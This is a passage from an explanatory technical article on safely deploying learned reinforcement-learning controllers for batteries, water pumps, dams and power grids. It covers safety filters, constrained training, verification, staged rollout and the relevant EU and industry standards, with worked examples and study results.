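A battery's management system, a small computer in the pack, disconnects the cells when their voltage, current or temperature leaves a safe range. A bad policy therefore mainly loses the owner money and shortens the battery's life. The consequences are more serious in a microgrid that has disconnected from the main grid, because an empty battery there can cause a power cut.

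Water pumps usually stop automatically at high pressure, and a float switch can stop them when a tank is full. Protection against an empty tank is weaker, because a low-level switch can start the pumps, but the pumps can deliver only a limited amount of water per hour. If a policy has let the tank run down before the morning peak, the town may run short of water even with every pump on.

A dam can do the most damage of the four. Many dams have an ungated spillway, a fixed overflow channel that carries water away once the lake reaches a certain height. It protects the dam but not people in the river below, who are endangered by sudden releases like the one at Cleveland Dam. A limit on how quickly the flow may rise therefore has to be enforced outside the learned policy, and preferably outside the gate-control program too, because that program was at fault in the Cleveland Dam accident.

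Protection layers are also designed on the assumption that the main controller will seldom trigger them. Suppose a high-level switch fails to stop the pumps one time in 100. If the old controller lets the water reach the switch once in ten years, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. A learned policy that keeps the tank nearly full might let the water reach the switch ten times a year, and the tank would then overflow about once in ten years. Before connecting a policy, an operator can count how often it reaches each trip point in simulation and compare that with the old controller's count.

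### Why clipping an action is not enough

The benchmarks force each action into the range the equipment allows at that moment. This keeps the simulated physics correct, but an action within every current limit can still make a later violation unavoidable. On Lake Como, for instance, the water can be at a permitted level that is too high for even fully open gates to prevent a flood once a big storm arrives.

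In *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard against this problem for a simulated house in Wellington, New Zealand. The house can draw power from an electric car's 70 kWh battery, which must stay above 20 percent charge and reach 80 percent by the time the car leaves. The charger adds about 10 percentage points an hour.

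Suppose the car is at 55 percent at 4 a.m. and leaves at 8. If the policy discharges it at full power for an hour, the battery falls to 44 percent, well within its limits. Three hours of charging then bring it to only 74 percent. The charge must therefore stay above a line that rises towards departure:

minimum charge = 80% − 10% × hours of charging left

Yuan and colleagues' guard checks every action and raises the car's charging power if the battery's next charge level would fall below the minimum, which is 50 percent at 5 a.m. A similar check on the heat pump keeps the house warm. Without the guard, the yearly cost fell from 3,273 to 3,025 New Zealand dollars, but the car missed its charging target on 122 days.

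A limit on a running total can also leave a controller with no permitted action. Yang and colleagues let a learned pump controller accumulate only slightly more risk than a trusted one. Suppose the learned controller has used its whole allowance by noon and its tank is far from the normal level. In the next hour, the trusted controller, with its tank at the normal level, would add almost no risk. The learned controller would add more whatever its pumps do, so every action would break the limit. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues hold back part of the allowance, in proportion to the square of the difference between the two tank levels, so that the trusted controller's action is always permitted.

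### How a predictive safety filter works

A predictive safety filter applies this idea to a whole plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a filter that can sit between any learned policy and the equipment. The policy proposes an action u_L. The filter then searches for a sequence of N actions, u₀ to u_{N−1}, that keeps the system safe and starts as close as possible to the proposal:

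minimise |u_L − u₀|

subject to:

- x₀ is the state measured now, and x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), where f is a model of the system
- every state x_i and action u_i is within its limits
- the last state, x_N, is in a set where a simple known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely

The filter applies u₀ and repeats the calculation at the next step. If the policy's proposed action u_L is safe, u₀ equals u_L and the filter changes nothing.

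Suppose the level in a tank must not fall below 3 m. It is 3.7 m at 5 a.m., and an hour of full pumping adds 0.6 m. Demand will lower the level by 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 m over the next four hours, and by 0.3 m an hour after that. The policy proposes no pumping before 6. A check of only the next hour would accept this, because the level at 6 would be 3.4 m. But even with full pumping from then on, the level would fall to 2.8 m by 9. To prevent this, the pump must run for at least 20 minutes in the first hour. With full pumping after that, the level is 3.6 m at 6, 3.4 m at 7, 3.1 m at 8 and 3.0 m at 9, when demand drops below what the pump can supply.

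The result depends on the model. If the pump is worn and adds only 0.5 m an hour, the same 20 minutes of pumping leave the tank at about 2.7 m at 9. The filter would detect the shortfall at 6, but its plan already calls for full pumping from then on, so it could not pump any more. A filter that used the lower rate would have pumped for the whole first hour and kept the level at 3 m.

Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits more for states further ahead, so that the real system stays within the true limits with a chosen probability. If the filter finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the last safe one. Wabersich and Zeilinger later warn, in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), that minor deviations from the model can still make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation that always has a solution and steers the system back to where the original filter works.

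An ideal filter would change an action only if the action would make a later violation unavoidable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives the formal definition. Practical filters usually intervene earlier because they plan over a limited horizon and add margins for error. Each unnecessary correction reduces the policy's savings.

Filters also help when regulations change. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026), which applies a filter to an excavating machine, notes that a predictive filter can handle limits that change during operation. At Lake Como, an engineer could set the new, higher minimum flow by changing one number in the filter. The old policy would still be trained for the old limit and need frequent correction, so retraining would remain worthwhile.

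Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove the need for a model by learning the filter. The learned filter keeps the mathematical form of a predictive filter, which makes it possible to certify formally that the system stays safe. In numerical tests, without real equipment, it gave better safety guarantees than a model-based filter and changed fewer actions.

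A filter also needs a safe action to fall back on. *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation via Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) shows that zero power always satisfies a battery's charge limits, so its filter always has a safe action available. Doing nothing is less safe elsewhere, since an idle pump lets the tank empty and a closed dam lets the lake rise.

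The quality of a learned policy still matters when a filter checks its actions. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) used a simulated power grid that had just lost a line to test a filter that looks one step ahead and replaces each rejected action with no action. The learned policy kept the grid running for 158 of 200 steps with the filter and 50 without it, but the load on the most heavily loaded line still peaked at an average of 14 percent above its limit. After an outage, doing nothing may leave other lines overloaded. A second policy, which chose from a short list of approved actions, kept the grid running for all 200 steps with its lines within their limits, and the filter seldom intervened.

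A safety filter is not an independent protection layer if it runs on the same computer as the policy and reads the same sensors. At Taum Sauk the level reading was too low, so a filter using that reading would have allowed the pumping that destroyed the reservoir.

### Why a limit on the average permits disasters

Training can also include the limits, usually as a penalty in the reward, but somebody has to guess the penalty's weight. Yuan and colleagues trained PPO five times with fixed penalty weights. One of the resulting controllers missed the car's charging target every day, and the other four broke the temperature limits.

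Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the guess with a stated limit. Alongside the reward, the simulator returns a cost, for example 1 for each hour in which a tank is below its reserve. The algorithm solves

maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

The common approach subtracts λ × cost from the reward and adjusts the weight λ during training. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit d and falls when it is below. The designer chooses d, which an operator can discuss in hours or metres, and training finds λ.

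Pan and colleagues compared ordinary PPO, trained only to cut costs, with a constrained version on a simulated transmission grid with 54 generators. Ordinary PPO ran the grid for £1.58 million a day, but it overloaded power lines at a rate of 36 percent and fell short of the required reserve at a rate of 7 percent. The constrained version eliminated the reserve shortfalls and cut the overload rate to 6 percent, but it cost more than twice as much, at £3.50 million a day. When the researchers reduced the lines' capacity by 15 percent without retraining either controller, the overload rate rose to 49 percent for ordinary PPO and 16 percent for the constrained version.

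The limit also applies only to the average. Suppose a utility allows one hour a week below the reserve. A policy with 99 perfect weeks and one week with 100 hours below the reserve meets that limit exactly. A chance constraint is stricter:

probability (total cost > d) ≤ η

With η = 0.1, at most one week in ten may exceed the budget. Yuan and colleagues require this to hold for every driving pattern within a set distance of the one in their survey data. To test each kind of limit, they switched off the guard on the car's charging and counted the weeks in which the car fell too far short of its target.

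| Limit used in training | Weeks over budget (target: at most 10%) | Cost per year (NZ$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 65% | 2,883 |
| Chance constraint | 18% | 2,997 |
| Chance constraint with a margin for changed driving | 9% | 3,028 |
| The same, also trained on harder driving patterns | 13% | 3,143 |

Only one version met the target, and the most elaborate one missed it. Even when a chance constraint holds, it does not limit how bad the remaining 10 percent of weeks are.

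With a separate guard checking every action, the car was ready every morning under every version and the λ weights stayed at zero throughout training, so the constraints in training hardly mattered. With imperfect forecasts, the complete controller cost 8.6 percent less than hand-written rules, which also met all the limits.

An MPC planner cost 18 percent less than the learned controller, but it missed the charging target on four days and left the house outside its temperature range for 1,443 hours. It planned for an average driver and apparently had no guard. Yuan and colleagues did not test the planner with the learned controller's guard, so the study cannot show whether the learned part was worth having.

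*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) turns hard limits on voltage and current into a cost because strict limits restrict what the algorithm can explore. A policy trained this way can still violate a limit in return for a saving. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025), a version of PPO penalized for voltage violations never quite eliminated them. Another algorithm avoided them with a layer that corrected each unsafe action, and it also learned more efficiently.

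Yang and colleagues' tests on rooftop water tanks compare a limit on average risk with their own guaranteed limit. The risk score below is each controller's worst result relative to a reference, so lower is better. The last two columns show the results when large random errors are added to the water demand.

| Controller | Energy cost (US$) | Worst risk | Energy cost, altered demand (US$) | Worst risk, altered demand |
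|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, keeps tanks near normal level | 7,344 | 2.04 | 7,610 | 4.09 |
| Learned, no limit | 6,169 | 6.17 | 6,516 | 11.00 |
| Learned, limit on average risk | 6,584 | 4.60 | 6,854 | 7.68 |
| Learned, guaranteed limit (λ = 0.4) | 6,872 | 2.76 | 6,901 | 4.36 |
| MPC with a learned demand forecast | 7,008 | 6.19 | 7,136 | 41.2 |

With the guaranteed limit, the policy kept 40 percent of the saving that the unlimited policy made over the trusted controller, and 65 percent when demand was altered. MPC had the worst risk of all under altered demand because its forecasts failed. In the normal test, its forecast error averaged 5 percent of the maximum. With an artificial forecast that was wrong by 3 percent, its worst risk was 2.52 instead of 6.19. A planner used as a safety check therefore needs to be tested with bad forecasts as well as good ones.

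### Proofs and policies that people can read

Testing covers only the situations somebody thought to try, whereas formal verification covers every input in a range. The small pump network from the discussion of changed conditions shows how:

pump flow = 1.1 × d − 3 × max(0, d − 98)

Suppose the utility requires the flow to be no more than 20 litres per second below demand for every demand d from 0 to 130. The formula has two straight pieces that meet at 98, so the largest shortfall must occur at an end of one of them. The condition holds at 0 and 98 but fails at 130, where the pump delivers only 47. The verifier therefore finds the heatwave failure without anyone having to choose a heatwave as a test case.

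A network with n such bending units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of pieces. The dam policy in Gym4ReaL has two layers of 16 units, so it would have at most 4.3 billion combinations, and verification programs can rule out most of them in groups. Networks with thousands of units are much harder to verify.

A proof covers only the property that was specified. It might show that the policy always releases at least 200 cubic metres per second in October when the lake is above 1.1 m, but not that this is enough to prevent a flood. To prove that the lake stays below the flood threshold, an engineer must also model the lake and assume a largest possible storm. If the assumed storm is large enough, no policy can keep the lake below the threshold.

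Anyone can also directly inspect a policy with so few inputs. The dam policy depends on the lake level, recent demand and the date, so a researcher could plot its release against the level for each month and show the twelve charts to the operators. They would see whether it empties the lake in March, and could compare the charts with their own rule.

Other designers restrict the policy from the start, as Ruddick does with decision trees. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks* (Ledesma, 2022) uses a linear policy, a weighted sum of the measurements, partly so that people can interpret it. An engineer can work out by hand how it would respond to any demand, including one that has never occurred. The controller learns from measurements without a model of the pipes, which small utilities often can't afford to build and maintain. A supervisor overrides any action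 predicted to take the system outside a predefined safe range.

A readable policy helps only if someone rereads it when conditions change. Ruddick's decision trees were readable, but one still applied its winter charging rule in spring.

### From old records to full control

An operator can give a policy responsibility in stages. The first is replay, in which the policy runs in the simulator with recorded inflows, demand or prices. Replaying the operators' own actions first is a useful test of the simulator. If it cannot reproduce the recorded lake or tank levels from the recorded releases or pump settings, its results for a new policy mean little. Replay works well for dams because operating the gates does not affect the rain.

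Where no good simulator exists, researchers can estimate a policy's value from logged decisions. The basic method gives each recorded day a weight:

weight = product over the day of (new policy's probability of the recorded action / operator's probability of it)

The estimate is the average of each day's total reward multiplied by that day's weight, so the days that count most are those when the operator happened to act as the new policy would. Such days are rare. If a new pump policy with no randomness agrees with the operator in 80 percent of hours, independently from hour to hour, it agrees for a whole day only 0.5 percent of the time (0.8²⁴), or fewer than two days a year. If the operators never do what the new policy proposes, the records contain no information about that policy. The method suits small changes to an existing policy and decisions that are made infrequently.

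A laboratory rig can fill part of the gap between records and a real plant. Ledesma tested the water controller on a small-scale network at Aalborg University in Denmark. The laboratory there was built to recreate events such as leaks and service interruptions, which no utility would cause on purpose. In *Improving Control of Energy Systems With Reinforcement Learning*, Tubeuf, Aus der Schmitten and colleagues at TU Wien in Austria trained a policy to start up a simulated pump-turbine, the reversible machine in a pumped-storage plant. They propose algorithms for evaluating a policy on the real machine without its random exploratory actions. Their next step is to move to a laboratory machine.

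In shadow running, the policy receives live measurements and computes its actions, but the existing controller stays in charge. This exposes missing readings, wrong units and clock errors. It would probably have revealed the faulty meter that led Ruddick's planner to forecast sunshine at midnight, without affecting operation. Shadow running cannot show the results of the policy's decisions, because the tank level the policy reads each hour results from the existing controller's actions. A simulator given the same live demand can estimate what the level would have been under the policy.

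In the next stage, the controller proposes actions and operators decide whether to take them. Lake Como's operator worked this way with the optimised rule in 1982. Operators should record why they reject a proposal, since repeated rejections often point to something missing from the reward, such as a boat race or a pump due for repair.

After that, the policy can act within a narrow band around the old controller's output. The band needs a limit on the total deviation over time as well as on the deviation at each step. If a policy may change Lake Como's release by 16 cubic metres per second, a tenth of the average inflow, it can move the lake's level by less than a centimetre a day. If it errs in the same direction for 30 days, the level will be off by 28 centimetres.

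Full control still needs an automatic fallback to the old controller. Sensible triggers are a missing or implausible reading, a filter that finds no safe plan, and measurements outside the range of the training data. The fallback must recover from any state the policy leaves the system in, so the operator should test it from the worst state the filter permits. A rule that works from a half-full tank may fail when the water level is 3.1 m just before the morning peak.

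### Laws, guidance and standards

The European Union's AI Act sets extensive requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including risk management, logging, human oversight and evidence of accuracy and robustness. *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, describes two ways a system can enter this class. It can be a regulated product or a safety component of one, or it can fall under a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure.

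For water, gas, heating and electricity supply, the list applies only to AI intended as a safety component. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's analysis of the European Commission's draft guidelines, calls this a "narrow gateway" with several conditions that must all hold. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. They give water pressure monitoring as an example.

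A learned program that monitors pressure and shuts down pumps would therefore probably be high-risk, but a policy that schedules the same pumps to save electricity probably would not. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* adds that a 2026 amendment narrowed the definition, so features that only assist users or optimise performance are no longer automatically high-risk if their failure poses no safety risk. A pump schedule that could leave fire hydrants dry may not meet that condition, so its classification can depend on whether separate safeguards would prevent this.

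The same amendment, which the Council of the EU text presents as a response to problems in implementing the Act, postponed the high-risk duties. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that they now start at the end of 2027 for electricity, gas, heating and water networks. The exact date is 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products, which include lifts, it is 2 August 2028.

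In December 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for infrastructure operators. The guidance, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers machine learning, including reinforcement learning, and mentions dams among the systems that can harm people. The agencies ask operators to understand AI, check that there is a business case for it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

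Several of the risks on CISA's list apply to the stages above. Models become less accurate as a plant changes, false alarms distract operators, and people who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. An operator who hands control to a policy should therefore keep practising without it. The guidance's examples of AI close to the machinery mostly involve prediction, such as detecting faults or forecasting maintenance. At higher levels, it suggests using AI to make recommendations to operators. None of these examples is a learned policy that runs a plant on its own.

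Older standards for functional safety, the engineering of equipment that must work when something else fails, set numerical requirements. IEC 61508, the general international standard, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. A level 1 function that acts only on demand may fail at most one time in ten, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct software faults at level 2 and above. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI in functional safety, TR 5469, which offers only guidance.

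Showing by testing alone that a component meets these levels takes many trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 100 demands, an engineer needs about 300 demands without a failure. For a rate below once in 1,000, the engineer needs about 3,000. A simulator can run that many trials in an afternoon, but the results show only that the component works in the simulator.

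IEC 61511, the version for the process industries, also requires engineers to assume that a controller fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless it meets the standard. The same limit applies to a learned policy with a flawless record in simulation, so the protection layers underneath have to be strong enough for a controller that fails at least that often.
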